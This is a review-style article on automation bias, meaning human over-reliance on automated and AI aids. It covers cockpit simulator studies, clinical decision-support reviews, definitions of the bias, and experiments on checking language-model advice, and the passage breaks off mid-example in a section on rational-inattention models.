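# Automation bias in AI-assisted decisions: causes, measurement and the effect of missing feedback

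## What automation bias is and where the term comes from

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated aid. An aid is any system that gives a person advice, alerts or a recommended decision, such as a cockpit warning system, a program that suggests prescriptions or a chatbot. People show the bias when they follow an aid that is wrong or miss a problem that it failed to flag. Aviation psychologists described the pattern in the 1990s, and researchers have since looked for it in medicine, the military, hiring and work with AI systems. Few of them doubt that these mistakes happen, but they disagree about the cause and about how many of the mistakes should be called bias.

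One of the earliest cases comes from *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992), which compared flight crews using a traditional paper checklist with crews using one of two electronic versions during a simulated engine fire. The automated checklist wrongly advised the pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning, while other cockpit indicators contradicted this advice. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), 75% of the pilots with the automated checklist followed the wrong advice, while 25% of those with the traditional checklist made the same error.

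Of the crews using a paper checklist, 25% made the wrong shutdown, compared with 75% of those using the electronic one, so the aid can account for only the fifty-point difference. Mosier and colleagues also had some crews work from memory, and concluded that anything that makes a checklist more automatic, including memorization, discourages crews from gathering information. The electronic checklist did so by encouraging crews to read the engine's state from the checklist instead of the engine's own instruments.

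### The definition from the cockpit studies

The name came a few years later. It was in use by 1998, when Mosier, the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues published *Automation Bias*, a study of airline-style "glass cockpits". Goddard's review, discussed below, credits the term to a 1999 paper by Skitka and her colleagues. The 1998 study used it for the errors people make when they let automated cues serve as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental rule of thumb. Here the rule might be that if the aid reports a fire in the left engine, there is one, and nobody needs to look at the temperature gauge.

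*Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024), a study of hiring algorithms, quotes a slightly different wording from 1996. The 1996 wording defines the bias as the tendency to use cues in this way and treats the errors as its result, whereas the 1998 wording defines the bias as the errors themselves. Under the 1996 wording, a pilot can have the bias all day and make no mistakes because the aid happened to be right all day.

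Both wordings cover the same two errors. A commission error is following an aid's wrong advice, as the pilots who shut down the good engine did. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of a pilot using autopilot who fails to correct a drift in altitude because no alert sounds, even though the altimeter reading clearly differs from the flight plan.

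*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that shows how researchers count the two kinds of error. Eighty students flew a simple simulator in which they had to track a target, watch gauges and press a button at points on a map. Half had an automated monitor that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the monitor could fail but that the other instruments never did. Across 100 events, the monitor failed to announce six and recommended the wrong response to six others.

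Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not report, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same events. Students with the monitor also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong recommendations. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six. There is no control figure for these commission errors because the students without the monitor received no recommendations.

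The same students also did better overall than those without the monitor, giving about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84. The aid helped more on the 88 ordinary events than it hurt on the 12 rigged ones, and it would have kept helping on balance as long as its failures stayed rare.

Omission and commission errors can occur at different rates. In her review of the field, Goddard found two studies by Skitka's group with more commission than omission errors, and a 1997 aviation study by Mosier and colleagues with an omission error rate of 55% and no commission errors. A single "rate of automation bias" that combines the two can hide these differences.

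### The review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt

Most people who cite a general figure for automation bias take it from *Automation bias*, a systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt published online in 2011 and in print in 2012. It defines automation bias as "the tendency to over-rely on automation". The reviewers searched five databases without a date limit and narrowed 13,821 papers to 74. Around thirty of these dealt with healthcare, mainly software that marks suspicious areas on medical images or interprets heart tracings. Nearly as many dealt with aviation, and the rest covered the military, general computer use and other areas.

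Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, the doctoral thesis that contains the review at greater length, calls negative consultations the clearest measure of the bias. A negative consultation is a case in which a person changes a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the aid's advice. To count them, a researcher has each participant answer once unaided, then shows the advice, then takes a second answer. Four clinical studies allowed such a count:

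| Study | Negative consultations, share of all cases | What else the study found |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman, 1999 | 6% | In 12% of cases the aid added a correct diagnosis that the doctor had missed |
| Westbrook, 2005 | 7% | Correct answers rose from 29% to 50% |
| Berner, 2003 | 8% | 21 switches in 272 cases |
| McKibbon, 2006 | 11% | Physicians chose their own electronic information resources |

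These numbers are less reliable than they look. Goddard notes that the studies mostly reported the switches in passing, without a control group. The highest figure comes from a study in which physicians searched sources of their own choosing, and changing one's mind after a search is quite different from following a recommendation.

The larger problem is that the percentages are shares of all cases, including those in which the aid was right and those in which the person was wrong to begin with. Following the aid cannot produce a negative consultation in either kind of case. The rate therefore depends heavily on how often the aid errs, which Goddard found the studies rarely reported.

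In her own experiment, 26 British general practitioners each wrote prescriptions for 20 invented patients, 520 cases in all, and the software's advice was correct in 70% of them. The doctors were right 50.4% of the time before the advice and 58.3% after it. Negative consultations made up 5.2% of all cases. But only about 15% of cases would have combined a correct first answer with wrong advice (30% of 50.4%, since the experiment assigned the wrong advice at random). In those cases, the doctors gave up a correct answer roughly one time in three.

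To compare wrong advice with no advice, the reviewers pooled four other studies, three on reading electrocardiograms and one on nurses checking medication orders. Participants who received wrong computer advice made the corresponding error in 231 of 427 cases, while those who received no advice made it in 172 of 407. Goddard reports a risk ratio of 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44), so wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by about 26%.

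That ratio compares error shares of 54% with the wrong advice and 42% without it. The cases were hard, and clinicians working without the aid often made the same errors. The aid therefore seems to have added about twelve percentage points, but counting only how often people agreed with the wrong advice would attribute the full 54% to it. This is also why Goddard prefers negative consultations, which use the person's first answer as the comparison.

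The reviewers also examined what makes the bias stronger or weaker. People relied on the aid more when they trusted it more and when they had less confidence in their own judgement. Those with less experience at the task were mostly more prone to the bias, although experienced users showed it too. Heavy workload, complex tasks and time pressure seemed to raise the error rate, but in one study harder trials made people look more closely and do better. More people followed wrong advice when it appeared in a prominent place on the screen.

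People relied on the aid more sensibly when it gave an updated confidence level with each piece of advice, and when it showed a system's status instead of a command. Findings on training and accountability were mixed. Two studies found that holding people accountable for their decisions reduced errors, but in a third, only those who already felt accountable made fewer errors. Many of these factors were tested in only one or two experiments, so they are better treated as possible influences than as measured effects.

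### What the shorter definition changed

The 1990s wording describes a mental process in which a person relies on a cue instead of looking for themselves. "Tendency to over-rely" describes a pattern of behaviour without specifying its cause. Goddard did not fully abandon the earlier meaning, as the glossary of her thesis still defines the bias as accepting computerised information "in a heuristic manner". But most later writers adopted the shorter definition, which does not identify the same people as biased.

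Meeting the older definition of automation bias is not the same as relying on automation too much. A pharmacist might accept every suggestion from software that is right 99 times in 100, because a proper check takes ten minutes. This fits the older definition, since an automated cue has replaced vigilant information seeking. Whether it is over-reliance depends on how much harm the wrong suggestion does, how often a check would catch it, and what else the pharmacist could do with the ten minutes. A doctor who carefully studies every heart tracing and weighs it against the computer's reading may still side with the computer far too often. That is over-reliance, but because the doctor has not skipped any step, the older definition does not obviously apply.

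Judging whether reliance is too high requires a standard, and a natural one is the best expected result the person could get with the information available. The reliance level can be defined as how often a person switches to the aid's answer when it differs from their own first answer. Over-reliance is a level above the one that would give the best expected results, and under-reliance is a level below it. Researchers have since built formal measures on this idea.

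In Skitka's simulator, the gauges were always right and the students knew it, so they should never have sided with the monitor against a gauge. Ordinary work seldom has such a clear standard. Friedman's doctors lost a correct diagnosis in 6% of cases and gained one in 12%. The 6%, the rate of negative consultations, doesn't by itself show whether they relied on the aid too much. It is over-reliance if they could have spotted the bad advice and kept all the good. But if they had no way to tell good advice from bad, they could have avoided the losses only by giving up the gains, so following the aid was sensible.

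### How recent writers define it for AI systems

Recent work on AI mostly still describes automation bias as over-reliance, but adds a condition. Jovchevski and colleagues define it as over-reliance on alerts or recommendations when other indicators conflict with them. By this definition, a pilot who follows a bad instruction when nothing on the panel contradicts it has made an error but has not shown the bias. Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish a weak form from a strong one. In the weak form, people follow the aid without consulting contrary evidence that is easily available. In the strong form, they are aware of the evidence and follow the aid anyway. The weak form is close to Mosier and Skitka's concept, while the strong form looks more like deference to an authority.

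*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, similarly defines automation bias as accepting automated recommendations "while disregarding contradictory information". *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines it as the tendency to "over-trust" a system's suggestions, and keeps the earlier distinction between commission and omission errors. This second definition treats the bias as an attitude, whereas Goddard treated it as a behaviour and Mosier and Skitka as a mental shortcut.

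The condition about contrary evidence suits a cockpit better than a chatbot, because a pilot can check the automation against an altimeter on the panel. Someone who asks a language model about a point of tax law may have nothing in view that contradicts the answer, and would have to look for it. The time and effort this takes is the verification cost, which can be high for fluent answers on unfamiliar subjects. A user who accepts a false answer without contrary evidence in view may be relying too much by Goddard's definition but show no automation bias by the 2026 one.

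Sources also disagree about workload. Goddard and colleagues list it as one of the factors that make automation bias worse, while Jovchevski and colleagues say that errors by an operator with an unreasonable workload can fall outside the concept. Two researchers could therefore watch the same overworked analyst approve a bad recommendation and disagree about whether they had seen automation bias. The plain sense of the term, over-reliance that shows in errors of commission and omission, has the advantage of leaving the cause open.

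### Complacency, trust and algorithm aversion

Complacency is monitoring an aid less closely than its error rate warrants. It concerns where people look, and it can last for months without causing an error if the aid works correctly. When the aid does fail, complacency tends to cause omission errors, which is why it overlaps so much with automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, argued that researchers had wrongly treated the two as separate, and explained both by how people divide their attention. Commission errors are easier to distinguish from complacency, since the person has at least noticed the advice and acted on it.

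Trust is an attitude towards the aid, which researchers usually measure by asking people about it. They measure reliance by watching what people do. Trust and reliance do not always match. The students in Skitka's study estimated the accuracy of the monitor's recommendations at about 82% on average, when it was 94%, yet they followed its wrong recommendations in about two thirds of the cases where a gauge contradicted it. They filled in the questionnaire at the end, so their low estimates may partly reflect failures they had noticed. Even so, if a survey found only moderate trust in an aid, an employer could infer little about whether staff were checking it.

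Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias. People reject a machine's advice even though following it would give better results. Jovchevski and colleagues cite 2015 experiments by Dietvorst and others, in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it afterwards, even though it still beat human judgement. Goddard points out that clinicians routinely switch off or ignore alarms, and that there is far more research on underuse of automation than on overuse. The same nurse could ignore one machine's alarms and accept another's dosage without checking it.

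### Ground truth and outcome feedback

Counting any of these errors requires ground truth, the correct answer to a case, established independently of both the person and the aid. In a simulator, the experimenter sets the ground truth by deciding which engine is on fire. For her prescribing study, Goddard had to construct it by writing scenarios with right and wrong answers and having prescribing experts check them. In daily practice, ground truth often becomes available late, or only for some cases. A bank learns whether the borrowers it accepted repaid their loans, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have done so.

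Outcome feedback is information, given after a decision, about what the correct answer was. Ground truth can exist without it. In many experiments on automation bias, the researcher has the correct answers but the participants never see them. Skitka's students, for example, received feedback on their performance after each practice trial, before the part that counted. Similarly, when a doctor drops a correct diagnosis for the computer's wrong one, the switch looks to the doctor like a rightful correction, and it will continue to unless someone later reports how the patient fared.

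### Four views of the cause

Researchers have explained these errors in four main ways. Skitka, Mosier and others in the cockpit tradition hold that people use the aid instead of checking for themselves, because checking takes effort and attention. A second view is that people often rely on a good aid about as much as they should, because doing so gives better results overall even though they occasionally accept a wrong answer. A third view attributes the errors to missing feedback. People rely too much on the aid because they seldom find out when it was wrong, and so have no chance to learn when to doubt it. The last view is that people have no general leaning towards machines, and accept or reject advice according to the task, the source and what they already believe.

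## The view that people rely on the aid instead of checking

The oldest of these explanations is that people rely on the aid because checking takes effort. A pilot who wants to know which engine is burning has to find the right gauges, read them and interpret them together. If a message on the screen already names the engine, most of that work seems unnecessary. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, quotes Skitka's group as saying that when automated cues are present, people seem less likely to "put forth the cognitive effort to seek out other diagnostic information".

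This explanation requires only that people find checking tiresome and have an answer available, which is true of almost everyone who uses an aid. They don't have to admire machines or think them infallible. The explanation fits omission and commission errors equally well, because people skip checking in both cases.

The aid often gives its cue before the person has formed an opinion, and the cue answers the question they were about to look into. They then turn their attention from the other sources to whatever else needs doing. Silence from the aid also works as a cue, because a person who expects an alarm for every problem will take silence to mean that there is no problem. Some people still look at the other sources, but because they already have an answer in mind, they look at a contradictory reading without taking it in.

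If people rely on the aid instead of checking, those with an aid should gather less information than those without one. Most experiments record only the final answers, so they can't show this directly. Some experiments on electronic prescribing tracked which drug references participants opened, and found that participants looked up less when the software was wrong than when they had no software. Participants who spent less time on the references also made more errors.

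### The same events with and without an aid

The standard evidence is a simulator experiment with eighty students, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) published as *Does automation bias decision-making?*. In one quarter of the screen, the students continuously tracked a target with a joystick, the task that took the most attention. The gauges, the map and the automated monitor's messages filled the other three quarters. A gauge that entered its red zone stayed there for up to ten seconds, so checking the monitor meant looking over at the gauge within that time.

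Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that both groups were told the instruments were completely reliable. The monitor failed to announce six events, and students working without it missed only 3% of these. The events were therefore easy enough to notice, and general inattention can't explain why students with the monitor missed so many more.

The 3% figure makes the unaided students' performance look slightly better than it was, because the experimenters counted any button press, even the wrong one, as noticing the event. On the 88 ordinary events, where only a correct response counted, the same students scored about 82%, compared with 94% for those with the monitor. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, people without the aid out-performed those with it, but this is true only for the events that the monitor missed.

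Some of the other results fit the explanation less well. If students had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, their tracking should have improved, but Skitka found no significant difference in tracking between the groups. The students with the monitor also didn't rate the session as easier or report trying less hard. They may have saved effort without noticing it, or used the attention to read the monitor's messages. The results don't show which, because nobody recorded where the students looked.

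The questionnaire at the end gives some support to the idea that students had handed the job over to the monitor. Those who agreed more strongly that it let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. But there were only 39 students, and they answered after making the mistakes, so these results can't establish whether the attitude or the errors came first.

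A follow-up experiment with 144 students tested ways to get people to check. Some students worked alone and others in pairs, with the second person helping to watch the instruments. Some saw the word "Verify" beside every recommendation, and some were told in training that they must verify each one. None of these measures significantly reduced either kind of error. Only students who were taught about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them made fewer commission errors, an average of 2.59 out of six compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training. They did not make fewer omission errors.

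If checking takes effort, it is plausible that reminders to verify don't help, because they don't make verifying easier. It is harder to explain why learning about commission errors would help when a direct order to check did not, unless people check more once they understand what the check is for.

### Not looking, or looking and siding with the machine

A student who follows the monitor when a gauge contradicts it may never have looked at the gauge, or may have seen the conflict and believed the monitor. Only the first is a failure to check. Skitka tried to separate the two with written scenarios that gave readers the information from both sources, so they did not have to look for it.

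In one scenario, 70 students imagined flying a plane with a damaged engine. The computer showed damage to one engine and the gauges showed damage to the other. Each student made 18 choices, and the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges changed each time. Skitka scored a choice for the computer as +1 and a choice for the gauges as −1, so a general preference for the computer would give a positive average. The average was 0.01 in this scenario, and −0.01 and 0.04 in two others, about an overheating car and a nuclear reactor. In the plane scenario, students mostly chose whichever source was more reliable.

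Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to check, not because they discount what the other instruments show. The scenarios support this, but besides removing the need to look, they stated exactly how often each source was right, which few real users know. They therefore could not identify people who would notice a conflict but still side with the computer because they greatly overrate it. Although the average was zero, many students in the plane scenario leaned moderately towards the computer, and about as many leaned towards the gauges.

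In the car and reactor scenarios, students also tended to follow whichever source indicated that they should act. In the reactor scenario, they leaned towards the computer when it recommended a shutdown (an average of 0.36) and towards the gauges when the gauges indicated that one was needed (−0.38). In the earlier simulator experiments, the monitor's wrong advice was always to act, while the gauges usually implied that no action was needed. Some of those commission errors may therefore reflect a preference for acting over waiting rather than automation bias. But this preference can't explain the omission errors, because those students did nothing.

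### One model of attention for both errors

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reviews experiments on complacency and automation bias, and argues that there is little reason to study the two separately if both come from not checking. Parasuraman and Manzey's model traces both to how people divide their attention.

The model has three interacting groups of causes: the characteristics of the person, the situation and the automation. For example, an operator might watch an automated pump while filling in forms by hand. The pump has rarely failed and the forms need manual work, so the operator attends to the forms. This shift of attention can lead to two kinds of error. If the pump fails without an alarm, the operator misses the failure, which is an omission error. If an alarm indicates the wrong valve, an operator who hasn't been following the readings has nothing to check the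 alarm against and may close that valve, which is a commission error.

This view predicts complacency when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, and the studies in the review support this. A person whose only job is to watch the pump should show much less complacency. The prediction does not extend to a high workload made up of one demanding task, because the operator then has no other task drawing attention away from the automation.

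According to the review, both experts and beginners show complacency, and simple practice doesn't remove it. The review also concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. "Cannot eliminate" would be safer, since one kind of training in Skitka's follow-up experiment cut commission errors by about a third. Still, if the cause is competition for attention, advice to be careful should have limited effect, because it doesn't reduce the operator's other tasks.

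### When the check itself is hard

Many people who follow wrong advice are doing only one task, as when a doctor reads a heart tracing with a computer's interpretation beside it. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed the evidence and found automation bias in single tasks of this sort, contrary to the prevailing view in human factors research. These tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and their answers were difficult to verify.

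Lyell and Coiera place the burden in checking the advice rather than in the person's other tasks. Confirming that a gauge is in the red takes one reading, but to confirm a diagnosis, a doctor has to hold several findings in mind, consider how they bear on one another and compare the result with other possible diagnoses. That can be nearly as much work as making the diagnosis from scratch, so the advice saves much effort only if the doctor doesn't check it properly. Lyell and Coiera therefore tie the bias to cognitive load, the demand a decision makes on a person's thinking, wherever that demand comes from.

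The evidence for this view is weaker than the argument for it. Lyell and Coiera note that few studies tested the bias against a control group and reported whether the difference was statistically significant. This gap is serious here because tasks with answers that are hard to verify are usually hard to do. Hard tasks produce many errors that only look like automation bias, as in Goddard's pooled studies.

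A direct test in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* also went against expectation, as neither more complex tasks nor interruptions changed the number of automation bias errors. The paper still identifies verification as the key to avoiding them.

The difficulty of checking can't be the only cause either, because Skitka's students could check the gauges at a glance and still followed about two thirds of the wrong recommendations. But that glance meant taking their eyes off a moving target. The two accounts agree better if the difficulty of checking includes whatever a person has to neglect in order to check. A gauge that is easy to check with nothing else to do is then hard to check while holding a joystick steady, whereas a difficult diagnosis is hard for everybody to check.

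### Making wrong suggestions harder to correct

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) directly varied the effort required to report an error. They asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a value "according to the AI", and participants judged whether it was correct. But the researchers had set the values by hand, copying the kinds of mistakes that language models make. Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong value as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the right one.

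The results come from seven tables, four of which had a wrong value. Participants who had to enter the right value made fewer corrections and accepted more of the wrong suggestions, as the effort explanation predicts. But they also rejected fewer of the right suggestions. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66% for the others, but the researchers found no difference after adjusting for participants' characteristics.

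The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to answer "incorrect". If it had made them stop reading the tables, their accuracy should have fallen. This habit is well known in survey research, where respondents who notice that a "yes" brings follow-up questions start to say "no". The requirement may also have made some people more careful, because anyone who searches the table for a better figure may discover that the AI's figure was right.

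The extra effort also came at a different point from the effort of checking. A participant who had found the right value had finished checking and only needed to type it in. Having to enter the correct value was a burden mainly for participants who suspected a mistake but hadn't worked out what the value should be. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people avoid the more laborious answer, but weaker evidence that they avoid checking.

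Participants in the study by Beck and colleagues caught 82% of the values with a spelling error, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those that belonged to another year or category in the table. They caught only 31% when they had to understand the reporting rules to see the problem. Lyell and Coiera would expect this pattern, but some of the drop must reflect how hard the rules were. Beck and colleagues could not measure how much, because they had no group working without suggestions.

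Two other results don't fit easily with an explanation based on effort. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. The researchers suggest that people were already doing their best, or that a one in ten chance of £0.75 was too little to matter. And among the 1,230 participants who had completed a survey about AI a week earlier, those with a less favourable view of it caught more of the wrong values. Disliking AI doesn't make a table quicker to read, though it might make people more willing to read it. It might equally make them quicker to reject what the AI suggests, and the sceptics did reject more correct values too.

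### Film questions and "I don't know"

People have to notice that they don't know an answer before they decide how to check it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this earlier step, with 3,132 participants. Each person was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could also consult a language model. The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions, and the model almost always got them wrong.

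In Studies 2 to 4, some participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In Study 3, they got a reminder of these payoffs at every question. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it.

| Study | Paid for accuracy | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
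|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the unpaid groups, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. This matters as much as the fall in "I don't know" responses, because it shows that people didn't use the AI only for questions they couldn't answer. If they had, they would have got about as many right as before, and only their "I don't know" responses would have become mistakes. Many people who would have found the right answer on their own gave the AI's wrong one. Some may have had an answer and dropped it. Others may never have tried to remember once they had the AI's advice, which is the explanation on this view.

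Payment made a small difference. With money at stake in Study 3, people consulted the AI on an average of 4.53 of the six questions instead of 5.27, and the share of "I don't know" answers among those with access to it rose from 2% to 8%. Among people with the same payment but no AI, the share was 41%. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining to answer, but they found no such interaction in any of the three studies.

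The partial recovery shows that at least some of the reliance was a matter of willingness, since the money did not teach anyone about films. The remaining reliance is harder to interpret. Under these rules, answering pays only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. The Study 3 figures imply that paid participants with the AI lost about six cents per question on average, while those without it lost about half a cent. Participants with the AI would have done far better by declining to answer nearly every question.

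But they didn't know that. In Study 2, average confidence on a 0–100 scale was 29.6 without the AI and 75.9 with it, and paid participants with the AI still averaged 73.5. Someone who is about 74% sure should take the bet. These participants may have weighed the payoffs sensibly but believed something false, in which case the problem was how readily they believed it. Paying people to be accurate gives them a reason to check only if they have some doubt.

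The reward of 10 cents for a right answer may also have been too small to make checking worthwhile, since confirming the colour of a cartoon turtle could take several minutes of searching. The researchers did not record whether anyone looked elsewhere, so the experiments can't show that people with the AI checked less. Marcoccia and colleagues leave three explanations open: people trusted the AI, having an answer available made the downsides of committing to one feel smaller, or the AI's fluency suppressed the uncertainty that would otherwise have made them pause. They also point out that nobody has tested whether the effect is as large when the AI is usually right.

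### Does "heuristic" explain anything?

Critics can object that the account is circular because it explains a pilot's decision to follow a wrong instruction by saying the pilot used the automation as a heuristic, then cites that same decision as evidence of the heuristic. They can make the same objection to newer terms such as "epistemia", the tendency to accept AI output because it sounds plausible instead of verifying it. Marcoccia and colleagues use this concept to interpret their results, but they didn't measure verification.

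The objection is fair against the word by itself. It is weaker against the claim that people skip checking because it takes effort, since that claim has testable implications beyond the error it was meant to explain. People with an aid should look at fewer other sources, and in the prescribing experiments they did. Their preference for the computer should disappear when the contrary evidence is already in front of them, and in Skitka's scenarios it did. Errors should also increase when checking is harder and decrease when accuracy is better rewarded, but the results on these two points are mixed. More complex prescribing tasks had no effect, a bonus did not help the emissions workers, and payment helped the film participants somewhat.

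The account also covers people who look at the evidence without taking it in. If an error without a check counts as neglect, and an error after a check counts as an inattentive check, then every possible error confirms the theory. Researchers can avoid this by measuring attention separately from the decision, for example by asking people afterwards what the gauge had shown. Someone who reports the reading correctly but followed the computer anyway did take in the evidence, so the explanation is wrong for that person.

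Even a complete record of where people looked, which could show that they checked less because an aid was there, would not show that they checked too little, since the time and effort of checking can outweigh the harm from the errors it would prevent.

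## The view that some errors are the price of sensible reliance

According to the second view of automation bias, many errors at work result from sensible reliance on an aid. A driver who follows a navigation app onto a closed road loses time, but would lose far more by studying a map before every trip. Similarly, someone who always accepts the advice of an aid that is right 95% of the time will be wrong in 5% of cases, but accepting the advice is sensible if those errors do less harm than the time lost to checking would. Each error still looks like a commission error to anyone who examines it afterwards.

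### When a check is worth its cost

The view rests on a simple decision rule. Checking pays when

(chance the aid is wrong) × (chance that checking catches the error) × (cost of the error) > cost of checking.

The left side is the average loss that a check prevents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an error causes 100 minutes of later work, and that a check takes 5 minutes and catches 80% of errors. If the aid is wrong in 5% of cases, a check saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4 minutes on average, which is less than the 5 minutes it takes. Checking breaks even at an error rate of 6.25%, and at 10% it saves 8 minutes, so it is worth doing.

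Over 1,000 cases, the totals are as follows:

| Aid's error rate | Errors, never checking | Errors, always checking | Minutes lost, never checking | Minutes lost, always checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 10 | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| 10% | 100 | 20 | 10,000 | 7,000 |

With the better aid, the person who never checks makes five times as many errors as the person who does, but still saves 1,000 minutes overall. An experimenter who counted only errors would call the person who never checks biased.

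But whether a check is worthwhile depends on how likely the aid is to be wrong in the case at hand, which may differ a lot from its average error rate. Suppose the 5% aid is wrong in 32% of the tenth of cases that are unusual, and in 2% of the rest. Someone who can recognise the unusual cases and checks only those spends 500 minutes and saves about 2,560, a better result than either policy in the table. A low average error rate therefore justifies skipping a check only if nothing about the case suggests it is an exception.

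The rule also implies that a sensible person may check least where mistakes are hardest to see. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants caught only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. If a five-minute check caught the same share, it wouldn't be worth doing even at a 10% error rate, because it would save only 3.1 minutes on average.

After an error is caught, someone still has to find the right answer. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) treats accepting the AI's answer, checking it and solving the problem alone as three separate choices, and counts this extra work as part of the effort of checking.

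*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) gives a similar rule for choosing between an AI's answer and working out one's own. A person who trusts the AI accepts its answer whenever its chance of being right exceeds their own chance minus a discount for effort. The discount is the effort of working out an answer divided by how much better off the person is for being right rather than wrong. If working out an answer takes 10 minutes and a wrong answer loses 100, the discount is ten percentage points, so someone who would be right 90% of the time alone does better to accept the answer of an AI that is right 85% of the time.

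The paper calls this over-reliance, although it also calls the choice rational. The person relies too much if accuracy is the only measure of a good result, but not if their time also counts.

If people follow something like these rules, they should rely less on wrong advice when it is easier to check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment consistent with this prediction. Source citations, which make a language model's answer quicker to verify, were associated with less over-reliance, while explanations alone increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. But the view that people simply avoid effort predicts the same result for citations. To distinguish between the two views, a researcher would have to show that people stop checking at about the point where it is no longer worth the effort.

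### Complacency and optimal monitoring

Human factors researchers made a version of this argument about people who monitor automated systems. Moray and Inagaki (2000), quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, object that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for missing a signal when the fault may lie in poor system design. A missed failure is not enough to show complacency. Complacency means monitoring too little, so researchers must first establish how much monitoring would have been best.

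Even an ideal operator will miss some failures, because nobody can look at every instrument at once. Suppose the best possible routine has the operator check a particular gauge every 20 seconds, and a fault shows on it for only 10 seconds. The operator will miss about half of these faults. Checking that gauge more often would catch more of them, but the operator would then miss more faults on the other instruments.

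Bagheri and Jamieson tried to supply the missing standard in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They modelled a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and rated the efficiency of each way of dividing attention among the tasks. They then applied the model to results from earlier experiments. Participants whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored less efficiently than the others, so they fell short of this standard. But their monitoring became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson conclude that this does not fit with complacency being the cause, since the monitoring of people who had grown complacent should have got worse during the session.

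Surprisingly, the model's optimal way of dividing attention was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas under the simple checking rule a more reliable aid needs fewer checks. The "optimal" level of monitoring therefore depends heavily on which penalties a model includes, and the same operator could count as complacent under one reasonable model but not under another.

Skitka's simulator experiment shows how hard the standard is to apply. Nobody told the students how to weigh missed gauge events against tracking accuracy, so no exact optimum exists for them. But students without the monitor noticed nearly all the events that it missed, and their tracking was not significantly worse. This suggests that the students with the monitor could probably have checked the gauges more often with little loss of tracking accuracy, which makes their omission errors difficult to defend as a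 sensible trade-off.

### Attention as a scarce resource

The economic version of the view uses models of "rational inattention". In these models, a person can learn more about a case by thinking harder or looking further, but each reduction in uncertainty takes effort. The person chooses what to examine, and how closely, so that the expected improvement in the decision is worth the effort.

Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, used such a model to study what happens when a machine supplies part of the information without any effort from the person, who can then concentrate on whatever remains doubtful. If the machine's input already makes one answer very likely, further thought adds little. They found that the machine's input always improves the overall accuracy of the person's decisions, although it can make some kinds of error, such as false positives, more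 common. So if a hospital saw more false alarms after installing an aid, that alone would not show that its doctors had begun to reason badly.

In this model, the machine's information is accurate but sometimes incomplete. That fits an aid that reads one scan correctly but has no access to the patient's history, though it fits less well for a chatbot that outputs a made-up court case. The model also includes only two possible states of the world, such as ill or healthy, and two possible actions.

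Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, looked beyond that simple case. They judged decisions by the payoff of the final action, without subtracting the effort spent on deciding. They proved that with two possible states, advice never lowers the average quality of a rational user's decisions, whatever the actions and payoffs, because it can only move the user's belief towards one state or the other. With three or more states, advice can lower the average quality by making the user stop looking for information that would have improved the decision.

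Their example has three kinds of patient and a treatment that a doctor can give or withhold. Out of 100 patients, 10 are severely ill and gain 3 points each from treatment, 30 are at low risk and gain 1 point each, and treatment harms the other 60, who lose 3 points each. Without advice, the doctor does better by examining patients before deciding.

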